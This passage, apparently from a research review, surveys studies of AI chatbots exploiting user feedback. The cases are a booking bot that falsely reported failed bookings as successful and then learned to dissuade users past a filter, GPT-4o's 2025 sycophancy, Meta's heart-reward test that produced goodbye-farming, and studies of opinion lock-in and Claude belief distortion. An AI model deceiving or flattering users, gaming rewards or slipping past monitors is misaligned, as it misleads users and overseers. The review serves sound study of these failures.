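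The study also shows how an outside standard can fail. The researchers had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests but reduced the harm only slightly, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data.

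Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a slower feedback loop, in which a language model learns opinions from its users and then influences them. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy observations and also consults the AI. The AI has learned from all of them, but each person treats its answer as independent evidence and so counts their own belief twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. If

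(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes certain of a wrong answer, and at or below 1 it converges to the truth. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. But this counts every additional person as more evidence. If the AI took an average, with λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people. The simulated people held opinions on questions from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority" that only summarized their views. On all four questions, opinions converged near one extreme. But copies of a language model may be easier to sway than people, so the simulation shows how such a loop could work but gives little evidence of how strong it is in practice.

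### Evidence from deployed systems

The clearest deployed case began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

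Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the update. Three days after the rollout finished, OpenAI began to withdraw the update. Users' approval had been both a training signal and part of the evidence for release, so the release test shared a weakness with the training.

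In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a controlled test at Meta. They trained a model to predict which chatbot responses would receive a heart emoji and added its score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
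|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, while the hearts come from real users. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart to begin with, so the 28% increase is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in every reply. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would turn helpfulness into a constraint.

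In both cases, the system found responses that an existing standard rated too highly. Neither case shows that users' standards changed. The flaw in the heart signal existed before training, and the prediction model stayed fixed while the chatbot learned to exploit it.

Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' own messages changed over time. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety showed downward effects, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, because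 other changes at the same dates could explain it. A narrower range of ideas is also different from a lower standard for judging the AI.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or take over their value judgments and decisions. The most common severe risk, that of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these effects received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

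Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often because those users said they regretted it. This suggests that ratings reflect a harm when the user notices it and can reward the system when the user doesn't. But the people who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different response.

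Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The preference model was a standard fixed in advance, and using it to choose from more responses did not raise or lower the rate of such behaviour much.

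None of these studies had the same people judge the same responses before and after months of using a system, which would show directly whether their standards had moved. Qiu and colleagues propose randomized experiments on the effects of such feedback loops. AI companies could run them on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users but not others.
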